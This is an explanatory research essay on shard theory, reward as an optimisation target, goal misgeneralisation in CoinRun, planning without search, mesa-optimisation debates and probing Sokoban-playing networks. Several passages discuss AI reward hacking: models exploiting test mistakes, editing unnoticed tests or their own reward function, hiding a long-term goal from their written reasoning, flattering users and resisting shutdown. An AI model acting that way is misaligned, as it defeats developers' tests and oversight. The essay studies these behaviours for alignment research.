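Quintin Pope and Alex Turner based a general account of values on this process in 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward in the person's brain, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Similar thoughts then come more easily in similar situations. Pope and Turner call a set of influences on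 decisions that forms this way a shard.

Their main example is a baby who likes juice. At first the baby moves its arms roughly at random, and one day a hand brings a juice pouch to its mouth. The sugar sets off an evolved reward circuit, and the brain strengthens whatever it was doing just before. After some repetitions, the baby has a reflex to grab juice it sees within reach.

Later the baby happens to turn round and sees a pouch behind it. The sight triggers the grab, which gets the baby juice, so the reward strengthens the turn as well. The baby starts to look for juice that is out of view, at least in places like those where looking has worked before.

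Meanwhile, the baby's brain has built a world model that includes juice, the kitchen and the baby's parents. The influences left by earlier juice can now act on the baby's thoughts as well as its arms. They might remind the baby of juice in the kitchen and make it more likely to carry out a plan to crawl there. Pope and Turner describe this as bidding for plans that the world model predicts will lead to juice. The bids favor methods that have led to juice before, so they don't especially favor one the baby has never tried.

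The baby now has a drive for juice and several ways to satisfy it. But the last stage assumes that something in the brain assembles plans and chooses between competing bids, and Pope and Turner do not specify how it does this. They give a better explanation of how past rewards could influence which plans a baby carries out than of how the baby became able to plan.

These influences, called shards, depend heavily on context. On the AXRP podcast in 2023, Pope discussed people who hide Oreos from themselves. Someone who balanced a fixed liking for biscuits against a fixed wish to be fit would gain nothing by hiding them. Pope explained that thinking about health in general activates one set of shards and seeing an Oreo activates another, so people hide the Oreos while the first set still controls what they do. Daniel Filan objected that he is vegan, and that this fairly abstract principle affects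 what he orders even when he is looking at a menu. Pope thought this was unusual and tentatively suggested that people learn to prefer consistent principles. But many people keep religious food laws, so abstract principles seem to govern ordinary meals more often than Pope allowed. He could reply that thoughts can activate shards too, but if anything can activate a shard, the theory rules out very little.

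### Is reward the target?

Pope and Turner argue that the baby comes to value juice rather than the reward signal that juice triggers in its brain. The signal strengthens the thoughts the baby is having when it arrives, which are about the pouch and its own hand. None of them are about reward, because the baby has no concept of a reward signal. Years later, the same person may learn that heroin would trigger the signal far more strongly than juice. By then they judge plans by the effects on their friends and work, and heroin would be bad for both. Udell gives the same explanation for why so few people take heroin even though they know what it does.

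Turner generalised this into the claim that reward is not the optimisation target, meaning that a network trained on reward will not generally pursue reward mainly for its own sake. Pope compares reward to a chisel that shapes a system's values. Turner's argument mainly concerned model-free methods such as the policy gradient rule, and he accepted that some people seem to care about reward itself.

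Existing drives may keep a person from trying heroin, but they may do little to restrain a learner that has already stumbled on a direct way to trigger reward. *Shard theory is it true for humans* describes rats that could press a lever to send current into a part of the brain where a psychologist named Milner had once put an electrode by mistake. They pressed it until they were exhausted and ignored food even when they were starving. Turner's account can explain this new drive, because each burst of reward strengthened the pressing that came before it, and a rat needs no concept of reward to keep pressing a lever.

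The writer gwern rejects Turner's claim. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Part of the dispute is about which systems the claim covers. A program that predicts the reward from each possible sequence of moves and picks the sequence with the highest prediction is built to optimise predicted reward. A network trained with the policy gradient rule has no such step unless training happens to produce one.

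Another objection is that Turner's claim may not hold for systems that can reason about their own reward. A commenter on *Shard theory is it true for humans* with 23 years in computational neuroscience accepted the claim for existing reward learners, but expected more advanced systems to predict reward better, work out what it is, and then make it their target. The heroin example partly answers this objection, since people can understand reward without making it their main aim. But this answer only works if other drives have formed first.

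Language models, however, learn about reward from their training text before reinforcement learning begins, so a model may already be producing thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. Turner later acknowledged that he had overlooked this in 2022. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did then, although he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

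Turner also distinguishes seeking reward from cheating on a task. A model that copies the expected answers into its program to pass a test may have no interest in the reward number. Even a model that writes "this will get a higher reward" may only mean that it will do well on the task. A model that reliably gave up finishing a task to get a higher number would be stronger evidence of reward seeking. The AI company Anthropic once trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly blatant cheating, then gave them the chance to edit their own reward function. The models edited it in well under 1% of trials. This fits Turner's prediction, but the models are now several generations old.

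### Objections from genetics and neuroscience

Pope and Turner assume that most of the brain's circuits start out roughly random and that experience shapes them, guided by fairly simple innate rewards. Findings from behaviour genetics seem to conflict with this. In 2015, Polderman and colleagues combined twin studies covering 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 49%, meaning that about half of the differences between people in a population were associated with genetic differences. Estimates for political values are around 40%, and growing up in the same home seems to have surprisingly little effect on many traits. The heritability of some traits also increases with age, although one might expect experience to dilute the effect of genes.

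Pope replied that the theory limits how genes can affect values but does not predict a particular level of heritability. Genes cannot easily specify a liking for a political party, because they have no way to locate that concept in a world model the brain has yet to learn. They can alter how strongly someone reacts to praise, danger or sugar, and those reactions shape the person's values throughout life. He suggested that breeders produced tame foxes this way, by selecting among animals whose reward circuits already varied. This answers the objection but makes the theory less specific, since it can now fit almost any heritability short of the extremes. The objection matters less for neural networks, which have no genome and usually start with random weights.

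A bigger problem for research on networks is that nobody has defined a shard precisely enough to find one. The theory does not specify how many parts of a network make up a shard, how strong its bid is, or how bids combine into an action. Without a mathematical statement of the theory, it is hard to derive a testable prediction. Udell calls shard theory a research program and expects, on general grounds, that it will probably fail. He also says it has no good explanation for why people get better with age at recognising which of their past actions were mistakes, since the innate circuits that assign credit should not improve as a person's understanding grows.

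Critics also say that the true parts of shard theory are mostly not new. Researchers had already described learned sub-policies that switch on in certain situations, and neuroscientists describe something like bidding in the lamprey, a jawless fish. Regions of its brain that control different behaviours, such as fleeing or tracking prey, send signals to a structure called the striatum, which lets the strongest signal through. One reader thought this resemblance made shard theory more likely to be right. The resemblance gives some support to the general idea of competing influences, but it is no evidence for the theory's more distinctive claims, such as that a network's final values depend much more on its history of rewards than on its design.

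*Shard theory is it true for humans* says that the theory does not explain how people direct their attention deliberately, for instance by deciding to listen to a dull lecture. Neuroscientists associate this ability with different brain networks from those involved when sights and sounds capture attention. Pope's answer on AXRP would be that a shard can respond to a person's own thoughts and influence the next one. A thought about being rude, for example, might activate an influence towards politeness. This allows for deliberate control but does not explain how the brain achieves it.

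### Tendencies learned from text

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. People in that writing get hungry, seek admiration and try to stay alive, so a model that predicts them well has to represent what they want and how they try to get it. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), which presents its argument as speculative, suggests that people acquire most of their values in a similar way. It treats values as mainly linguistic concepts that people learn without reward and later connect to behaviour, partly through rewards and innate reactions.

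A model can predict how a character with a drive will behave without having that drive. It can continue a story about a miser and then one about a saint without carrying either character's aims into the next conversation. A tendency would belong to the model itself if it appeared across many conversations and prompts, including ones that don't call for it. Developers make this more likely when they train the model further to play one character, an assistant, because this training strengthens some of the tendencies the model learned from text and weakens others. When a model flatters its users or resists being shut down, the behaviour could come from the training text, the reward or both.

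Training on text can even make a model seek reward. Turner worries that models trained on many stories and essays in which clever AIs will do anything for reward will come to represent themselves as clever AIs and seek reward too.

### One task, three motivations

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research compare such possibilities using the single principle that training favours a motivation to the extent that the behaviour it causes gets that motivation selected. Reward is the most obvious form of selection, but developers also select when they decide which models to release or discard.

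Suppose developers train a model to repair a calendar program that shows every meeting an hour late. The model gets a reward of 1 if the repaired program passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise. Three models with different motivations could all make the same repair.

| Model | Why it repairs the program | What it might do if it could edit the tests unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Passing the tests earns reward | Edit them if that is easier |
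| Bundle of context-bound drives | A wrong time on the screen prompts it to look for the cause, and a failed test prompts another attempt | Depends on which drives the editable tests activate |
| Model with a long-term goal, such as spreading copies of itself | Developers might retrain or discard a model that fails | Whatever makes it more likely to stay in use |

If models with the three different motivations all write the same code, they earn the same reward, and the developers cannot tell them apart from the test results. The developers could read the model's written reasoning, but a model with a long-term goal has a reason to leave that goal out. Which motivation the model ends up with then depends on factors other than its behaviour, such as which one its earlier training made easiest to reach.

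Small differences in behaviour can matter over a long training run. Suppose 10% of a population of models are reward-seekers, which pass 95% of tasks because they exploit mistakes in the tests, while the other models pass 90%. If each round keeps models in proportion to how often they pass, the ratio of reward-seekers to other models grows by a factor of 0.95/0.90 per round. Reward-seekers make up about 25% of the population after 20 rounds and 62% after 50. Real training adjusts one network and doesn't breed a population, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the pressure. If developers found the exploits and discarded the models that used them, the share of reward-seekers would fall instead.

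Turner had already argued that selecting for reward cannot single out reward-seekers, because it equally favours models that seek anything else that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only for reaching a red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours getting reward. Critics reply that fewer things always accompany reward as training becomes more varied. If a model learns to write poems, prove theorems and repair calendars, a high grade may be one of the few things its successes have in common. But a bundle of drives can also cover varied tasks, with different drives for poems and for programs, so varied training alone does not determine whether a model will seek reward.

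### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right of the level in training, so the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level produced the same behaviour. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents kept their skills but used them for something other than the intended goal. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it.

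They also found signs that the agents had not learned one clear substitute goal. The part of the network that estimated future reward seemed to respond to the wall at the end of the level, while the part that chose the moves mostly tended to go right. Describing the agent as wanting to reach the end would miss this difference. A tendency to go right is at most a minimal drive, and it doesn't require a plan.

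In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. The help improved their performance, but agents that used their own internal activity to decide when to ask tended to ask only after making a mistake. Analysis suggested that the agents did not represent the coin. If so, they were not choosing the end of the level over the coin, because training had never required them to detect the coin.

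*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested a way to reduce that kind of failure in grid worlds such as the mouse's. Ordinary training on randomly generated levels still produced agents that pursued the wrong goal when few levels distinguished it from the intended one. The paper's method trains an agent more often on levels where its score falls furthest below the best possible score. An agent with the wrong goal scores badly on the levels that distinguish the two goals, so it trains on those levels more often. Agents trained this way were more likely to pursue the intended goal, though the method did not always find the best policy. The training program must also be able to generate such levels, which is much easier for mazes than for the tasks people give to language models.

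## By what routes could drives produce a long plan without a search?

A system that never looks ahead can still behave purposefully for a long time if it has learned during training how good each situation is and always moves to a better one. Other routes rely on a world model, a memory, other people's routines or written text. The routes differ in how much of the work is done during training rather than during action, and in the circumstances in which they fail.

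### Stored values, one step at a time

In a corridor with food worth 1 at the end, the cell next to the food is worth 1, because a single step from there earns the food. If each further step away multiplies the value by 0.9, the next cell is worth 0.9, and a cell ten steps from the food is worth 0.9⁹, about 0.39. An agent that starts there and always steps to the neighbouring cell with the higher value will reach the food, although it never considers anything beyond its next step.

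Training does nearly all the work here. In a common method called temporal-difference learning, the agent calculates an error after every step:

error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the cell the agent left, s′ the cell it entered, r the reward on that step and γ the discount, 0.9. The agent then changes V(s) to reduce the error. Suppose all the values start at zero and the agent corrects each error in full. The first time it wanders into the food, only the last cell before the food gains value. On the second trip, the cell before that rises to 0.9. The value spreads back by one cell per trip, so it reaches the starting cell on the tenth trip.

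An equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman explains why such a short-sighted rule can find the best long path:

V*(s) = max [r + γV*(s′)]

V*(s) is the largest discounted total of reward that any behaviour could collect from s. If the agent always takes the move that maximises r + γV*(s′), where r is the move's reward and s′ is the next state, then V*(s) = r₁ + γV*(s₁). Applying this again at s₁ gives V*(s) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V*(s₂), and so on. After n steps the last term is γⁿV*(sₙ), which shrinks towards zero. The discounted rewards the agent collects therefore add up to V*(s), so no other route collects more. In the corridor, the rewards are nine zeros and then the food, which contributes 0.9⁹.

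So exact values make looking ahead unnecessary. But the agent has no plan, because it represents none of its later steps. Its starting cell would also be worth 0.39 if a snack worth 0.39 were one step away, and the number alone does not distinguish the two cases.

Stored values go wrong when the world changes. Suppose the food is four steps beyond a junction, and a side passage from there reaches it in nine. The agent has learned that going straight is worth 0.9³, or 0.73, and that the side passage is worth 0.9⁸, or 0.43. Then someone builds a wall just past the junction. The agent walks into the wall and stays at the junction, where going straight still has the highest stored value. The update therefore lowers the value of going straight only to 0.9 × 0.73, or 0.66, and the agent walks into the wall again. Five collisions make the two options equal, and a sixth makes the side passage better.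 If the agent corrects only a tenth of each error, which learners often do to average out noise, it needs 53 collisions to switch. A network whose weights no longer change will never correct the error, though it may avoid the wall if it can see it and met similar walls in training.

Distance is the other problem, because from a hundred steps away the food is worth only 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.00003. A crumb worth 0.001 in the next cell is worth over thirty times as much. With such a steep discount, eating the crumb first is the better choice, so a trail of crumbs leading the other way could keep the agent from the food even if all its values were exact. Small errors also matter more at this distance, because neighbouring cells differ in value by only about 0.000003. If the network's estimates were off by a thousandth, they could not show the agent which way to go.

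With a factor of 0.99, the food is worth 0.37 at a hundred steps but only about 0.00004 at a thousand. A discount closer to 1 extends the agent's reach but makes the values harder to learn, because each one depends on more of an uncertain future. Longer steps also extend the reach. A hundred one-second steps cover less than two minutes, while a hundred one-day steps cover more than three months, although the agent then needs some other way to get through each day.

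So far the food has been worth 1 however hungry the agent is. In *Reward Bases*, a model of how animals pursue several types of reward, the agent keeps separate values for each type and weights them by its present needs. Suppose food is six steps to the left and water three steps to the right. The cell to the left is worth 0.66 for food and 0.73 for water, and the cell to the right is worth 0.53 and 0.9. If hunger and thirst both have a weight of 1, the totals are 1.39 and 1.43, so the agent goes right. If the weight of thirst falls to 0.5, the totals are 1.02 and 0.98, and the agent goes left without having learned anything new. If a weight could change from negative to positive, the model would also fit the behaviour of the rats that rushed to the salt lever once they were short of sodium.

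### Between stored values and search

Peter Dayan's successor representation stores more than a value but less than a full world model. For each situation, it stores how often the agent can expect to be in every other situation later, with later visits counting for less. The agent calculates values from these predictions:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

M(s, s′) is the discounted number of visits to s′ after starting in s, and R(s′) is the reward found there. Suppose a left passage leads to a left room and a right passage to a right room, each one step away. From each passage, M is 0.9 for the room it leads to and 0 for the other room. When the agent learns that the right room contains food worth 1, it changes only R for that room, and the value of the right passage immediately becomes 0.9.

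Russek, Momennejad and colleagues tested this in simulations based on the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments with rats in mazes (*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, 2017). Each agent first explored a maze at random. The researchers then placed it directly at a location with a reward several times. Back at the start, the agent with the successor representation could immediately take the shortest path to the reward. An agent with ordinary stored values could not, even when the researchers let it look one step ahead, because it had never walked from the start to the reward.

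But the same method failed when the researchers blocked a path. M contains total visits, not the individual steps behind them, so one encounter with a barrier does not correct the predictions for cells further back. A system that searches with a world model can handle both changes because it recalculates everything from single steps, but it needs more computation at the moment of choice. The successor representation needs only one weighted sum for each option, but its table grows with the square of the number of situations. Even if only the mouse's position varied in its 13-by-13 grid, the table would have 28,561 entries.

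Experiments can also distinguish these methods in people. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task in which participants see two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a different reward. They see the sequences again from the second picture onwards, with either the rewards or the final pictures swapped. They then choose between the two opening pictures, which they have not seen since the change. Either swap reverses the right answer, but the successor representation adapts immediately only to swapped rewards. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, people also have difficulty when the transitions change. Some choices that seem to involve thinking ahead may therefore come partly from stored predictions.

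Russek and colleagues also simulated agents that update their predictions between choices by replaying past experience. After hitting a wall once, such an agent could replay remembered steps while it rests until its predictions fit the new layout, then take the side passage on its next trip. An observer who saw only that trip might think the agent had worked out the route on the spot. Replay methods do worse when the agent has too little time to replay or when the situation is truly new.

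### Drives that bid on proposals

An agent with a world model can predict that the straight route now ends at a wall. In shard theory, each drive adds support for plans that such a model predicts will satisfy it. During training, the system learns the model, habits that determine which plans it considers, and how strongly each drive responds. When the system acts, it generates a plan, predicts the result and adds up the drives' support for it.

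Suppose the baby who likes juice thinks of crawling to the kitchen. The drive for juice adds 0.6 to the plan's score and tiredness subtracts 0.2, which leaves 0.4. The baby acts on any plan that scores above 0.3, so it sets off. Crying for a parent would have scored 0.7, but the baby never thought of it. Kenji Doya proposed a similar brain circuit, which would predict the result of one action and accept the action if the result seems good enough. Russek and colleagues point out that this circuit predicts only one step ahead, and that it is unclear how it would compare several actions or add up rewards over several steps. To judge the trip to the kitchen in one step, the baby's world model would have to predict in larger units, such as "I will be in the kitchen", and skip the individual movements.

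Whether bidding is already a search depends on how many plans compete, what decides between them and whether the system represents an objective.

| How the system chooses | What decides | Is one objective represented? | Is it search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It considers one plan and accepts or rejects it | Whether the total bid passes a threshold | No | No |
| It considers plans in turn until one is acceptable | The same threshold | No | Borderline, since it never looks for the best |
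| It considers several plans and takes the one with the highest total bid | The sum of the bids | Disputable | Yes |
| It scores several plans against a stored goal | The goal | Yes | Yes, and also explicit optimisation |

The third row is the hard case because the system may be searching without one lasting objective. The sum of the bids ranks every plan, so someone could call it an objective. But it may exist only while the system is considering a plan, and it changes whenever hunger or the surroundings change.

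Oliver Sourbut would define search more broadly. In *Deliberation Everywhere*, he divides deliberation into proposing, promoting and acting. In his example, someone recognises a type of mathematical problem, recalls the right method, thinks it will work and applies it. Sourbut counts this as search, even though the person considered only one proposal, because they could have rejected it after evaluating it. It would not count under the stricter definition, which requires a choice among several candidates.

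The number of candidates is also a poor measure of how much the comparison narrows the choice. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, part of the 2019 work by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, measures selection in bits, where each bit halves the remaining possibilities. Suppose a million plans are possible, habit brings four of them to mind and the bids pick one. Narrowing a million plans to one takes about 20 bits, of which habit contributes about 18 and the bids 2. This system does search, but it would behave sensibly most of the time even if it picked one of the four at random.

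Bidding fails when no good plan comes to mind, or when the world model wrongly predicts that a bad plan will lead to juice. It doesn't require every drive to have its own planner. A reader of *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay on what search inside a network might look like, expects networks to develop generally useful circuits for prediction and problem-solving that many shards use. For example, a drive for juice and a drive for company could both use one mental map of the house.

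### A memory that keeps a commitment alive

The strength of competing drives changes from moment to moment, so an agent halfway to food may turn back for water when it becomes slightly thirstier, then turn towards the food again, and reach neither. Recurrent networks, which pass some of their internal activity from one step to the next, can avoid this by keeping a record of what they have started. Training determines what sets the record, how it affects later moves and what clears it, so the network only has to maintain it while acting.

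For example, suppose hunger is at 0.6 and thirst at 0.5. The network sets off for the food, and its memory adds 0.2 to hunger until it has eaten. Thirst now has to rise above 0.8 to interrupt the trip. The network finishes the trip without comparing the two options again at every step. Molinaro and Collins report an experiment in which people kept going to their first target after a disruption had moved them closer to another, and something similar may explain why.

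The memory has to last. A memory that keeps 90% of its strength at each step has only 12% left after 20 steps, while one that keeps 99% has 37% left after 100 steps. Some recurrent networks have gates that can hold a signal almost unchanged until something clears it, which allows much longer commitments.

A record such as "fetching the key for the chest" represents a subgoal and influences the present move, so it counts as a simple plan. It doesn't specify the steps, which must come from stored values or one of the other routes. A commitment can also persist after it stops being useful, for instance when someone else has already taken the food and the network has never learned to give up the goal.

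Hubinger and colleagues expect memory to make inner search more likely too, because a network that can save intermediate results has more time to finish a long calculation. A lasting subgoal in a network's memory could therefore come from either a search or a learned association between hunger and a familiar errand. Researchers face this ambiguity in networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

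### Routines copied from others

A system doesn't need to discover the steps of a plan if it can copy them. Elias Schmied thinks most long human plans consist of copied routines, and a language model's training text contains an enormous number of routines, from recipes to accounts of how people founded companies. A drive then only has to select a routine and start it, because each finished step cues the next.

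Ivan Vendrov doubts that search sets humans apart from other species. In the discussion under his *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), he attributes human success to language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge over generations. A reader replied that a bundle of heuristics could not produce a printing press or a steam engine without long evolutionary trial and error, and that people invented both without generations of selection for better engineers.

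A system can also copy the results of a search. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, combines a network that suggests moves with a handwritten search that explores their consequences. Training makes the network's suggestions more like the moves the search chose. One participant in the discussion of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* believed that without the search, the network still plays at the level of an International Master, well short of the full program. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares networks of this kind to a grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on heuristics formed over years of slower calculation. It is unclear whether the network itself also searches, and participants in the discussions of both texts disagreed about it.

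Copying becomes less reliable as plans get longer. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes a hundred-step routine without error only 37% of the time. A drive can help because it is directed at the result. A hungry cook who finds the oven cold will turn it on, but someone who merely repeats the motions will put the cake in anyway. The cook still needs to know what ovens are for, and copying a routine does not always teach the reasons for its steps.

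### Plans written out and followed

Language models can write a plan down. This matters because a model does only a limited amount of calculation for each token (a word or part of a word). Vendrov gives a rough limit of 50 successive steps for a single pass through a modern network. If the model writes 1,000 tokens and reads them back as it goes, the last token can depend on up to 50,000 successive steps.

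A short-sighted drive can also produce a long plan with the help of written text. Suppose training has given a model a tendency to do whatever would please the user next. When asked to organise a conference, the model writes a list that begins with booking a venue and inviting speakers, and saves it to a file. Each time it opens the file, it reads the next unfinished item, which triggers the same tendency. The work may continue for months even though nothing inside the network represents a months-long aim. The model learned the habits of writing and following lists in training, but it produced this particular list while acting.

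The list is a plan in the ordinary sense, and whether the model searched for it depends on how it wrote it. A 2024 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare lists two search methods side by side: chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, and best-of-N, in which a program generates several answers and picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-N is clearly a search. A chain of thought that goes straight from the request to a list considers only one plan, but one that compares three venues and picks the cheapest contains a small, readable search.

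A written plan may also have no effect. The model might ignore its list, or write a reasonable-looking list for something it would have done anyway. One way to test this is to swap two items in the file and see whether the model's actions change order. If the model follows the list, it may follow a bad one just as closely, and it can lose access to the plan once the text is longer than it can read at once.

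### Does training favour inner search?

All these routes could exist and still be rare if training usually produces search instead. Hubinger and colleagues gave two reasons to expect search, one of which is compression. A list of every turn through a large maze is long, but a general method for finding paths is short and works in every maze. If training favours simple solutions, it might produce the general method even when the network is trained on a single maze.

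The other reason is variety. Their simple model imagines N situations that each require completely different behaviour. Training has P bits of selection to spend. Spending f(x) of them gives the network a search that contributes x bits in every situation, and training spreads the rest evenly across the situations:

selection per situation = (P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and a search uses 500 of them and contributes 20 bits to each situation. With ten situations, training without search provides 100 bits for each, and training with search provides 50 + 20 = 70. With a hundred situations, training without search provides 10 bits for each and training with search provides 25. The two are equal at 25 situations. Readers objected to the assumptions, arguing that the language model GPT-2 handles many tasks with the same method of predicting text, so the tasks do not need completely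 different behaviour. They also argued that a good search requires knowledge of its surroundings, so it will need more bits as those surroundings become more varied.

Vendrov disputed the argument from compression because the shortest program for a task can be extremely slow. Bogosort, for example, sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. Ten cards have 3,628,800 possible orders, so this takes millions of shuffles on average. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent, by contrast, trains a network whose size and number of computational steps are fixed in advance, so a search uses up calculation and memory that the network could have used for better heuristics. Vendrov therefore expects something more like a bundle of heuristics, or control systems that, like a thermostat, compare the present state with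 a desired one and reduce the difference.

By search he means a process that evaluates many candidates before returning the best. John Wentworth replied two days later, in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), that this poorly describes how capable planners work. To plan a trip to the supermarket, a person with a full calendar first looks for a free hour, because time is what they lack most. Then they pick a shop near wherever they will be, and perhaps move the trip to the evening so that the frozen food doesn't melt, without ever listing complete trips. Wentworth counts any process as general-purpose search if it can take a wide range of goals and return a plan for each.

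He gave two reasons why such a process would be worthwhile. First, heuristics can be general, so a planner does not need new ones for every goal. Someone in a maze can ignore the walls for a moment, measure the straight-line distance to the exit and try the directions that shorten it, and this works for many destinations. Second, search is recursive, so the same procedure can solve a problem and its parts. For example, finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves finding one from Los Angeles to Sacramento. A planner can therefore use one compact procedure many times, whatever the goal.

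In the comments, Vendrov accepted much of this. He called the argument from general heuristics strong and said it made him considerably more inclined to expect inner search. But he thought recursion would favour search only in recurrent networks, which can apply the same part repeatedly, and not in transformers. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, pass information once through a fixed series of layers for each token. A transformer that writes out its reasoning partly overcomes this limit, because it runs through the same layers again for every token.

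Vendrov still rejected the argument from compression. He thought training favours small weights, which is different from favouring short descriptions. If it favoured short descriptions, engineers should be able to shrink a model such as GPT-3 by a factor of ten or more, but he put the practical limit at about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that halving the size was already a lot, and that he had some mathematics suggesting that favouring small weights and favouring short descriptions might be roughly equivalent. Vendrov agreed that such a result could change his mind.

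Part of the disagreement is about what counts as search. Vendrov says human problem-solvers evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities directly, which he considers "not very search-like", while Wentworth treats human problem-solvers as his main example of search. *Searching for Search*, published later that year, admits that researchers don't really know what search is. If search requires comparing complete plans, Wentworth's shopper may reach a long plan mostly without it. But the shopper represents a goal, and could use the same abilities to pursue a completely different one. A bundle of drives might not have this flexibility. If all its routines are for getting juice, someone would have to retrain it to fetch water.

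Thane Ruthenis also argued that agents in the real world often face situations for which they could not have memorised even an approximately correct response, and that if failure is fatal, only those with a general ability survive. One participant in the discussion of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* invented a game to make the point. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string of characters, and after each turn a scrambling function replaces the string with an unpredictable new one. After ten turns, the first bit of the result decides who wins. The scrambling leaves no pattern for a heuristic to use, so a player has to work through all the possible continuations, 1,024 at the start. The person who had argued that heuristics could be enough replied that he was talking about realistic tasks, which he admitted he couldn't yet define.

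A network can't have memorised the answer to a new task, but it may have learned a general rule that solves the task without a search. Long division works on numbers that nobody has divided before. Someone who keeps one hand on the wall will get out of any maze whose walls are all connected, although often by a long route. The argument from novelty is strongest for tasks where no such rule exists or where following it takes too long, and nobody knows what share of useful work consists of such tasks.

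Experiments may settle more of this question than definitions can. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that small networks trained on the knapsack problem (packing the most valuable items within a weight limit) will use heuristics rather than rediscover the standard exact methods. A reader pointed to an experiment in which a 12-layer transformer learned from examples in its prompt about as well as a small network trained with 5,000 steps of gradient descent. The reader concluded that the transformer must be running something close to a general learning algorithm. But 12 layers are too few to carry out the same 5,000 steps, so similar performance does not show that the transformer uses the same procedure.

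Even Vendrov expects that training might produce search in randomised mazes, which have few regularities for heuristics to exploit. Researchers can also check for search most easily in mazes and puzzles, so finding it there would not show whether training produces it in a network that answers emails.

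## Do trained networks plan ahead without being built to?

Researchers have looked for plans mostly in networks that play games, because a game has clear rules and a route or a sequence of moves is easy to recognise. The most studied game is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner that isn't a target is stuck there and the level is lost. A player who pushes each box to the nearest target will often block the way for the next one.

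### More time, more solved levels

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid. The network received a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for getting a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off, with a small penalty for every step. It had no built-in world model or search procedure. It had three layers and ran through them three times before each move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for a network with a built-in way of simulating future steps.

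Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, and expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from fairly few examples and do better with more time. To test the effect of time, they made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while it kept receiving the same image of the board. It then solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network did not improve with the extra time. The agent's improvement suggests that it works out part of its answer during the game, since a rule that maps each board directly to a move would give the same answer however long it waited.

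This test cannot show what the network does with the time. Guez and colleagues themselves asked whether a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly should count as planning, and under their behavioural definition it would. Later researchers had to look inside the networks to tell planning from a good imitation of it.

### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same design, with about 1.3 million weights. They treated plans and search as separate findings and counted choosing among partial plans as search too.

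Researchers trained probes on the network's activity to find plans. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board, and one probe used each square's numbers to predict which way a box would next move from it. Together, these predictions trace a route for each box. The probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the activity to see whether the agent's moves would follow. They made the smallest change that would raise the probe's score for a chosen direction to a set level:

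h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / |p|²

Here h is the activity at a square, p is the probe's weights for that direction, h·p is the score, and α is the target score. Suppose each square has only two numbers, with h = (1, 1) and p = (3, 4). The score is 3 + 4 = 7. To raise it to α = 32, the formula adds (3, 4) × 25/25 to h, which gives (4, 5), and the new score is 12 + 20 = 32.

After such changes, the agent pushed the box in the chosen direction 49% of the time. In many failures, that direction would have trapped the box. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without an obvious trap. A similar probe for the agent's own steps had much less effect, 7% on average and 21% at best, so the network seems to hold its plan mainly as routes for the boxes. When the researchers imposed a poor plan and then stopped interfering,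 the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

The probes also showed that while the agent waits, the routes grow longer and match its later moves more closely. Waiting six extra steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%, and waits of more than 16 steps were slightly less useful. On the levels that the agent could solve only with the extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it did not wait.

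The agent sometimes gives itself extra time to plan by walking in a small circle before touching any box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles, most of them beginning within the first five steps of a level. The accuracy of the plan rose by 0.96 points per step during a cycle, compared with 0.60 at similar moments outside cycles. When they forced the agent to wait for six steps first, about three-quarters of the early cycles disappeared. The agent need not recognize that it needs more time. If it happened to circle at the start of a hard level, it would solve the level more often, and training would strengthen the circling.

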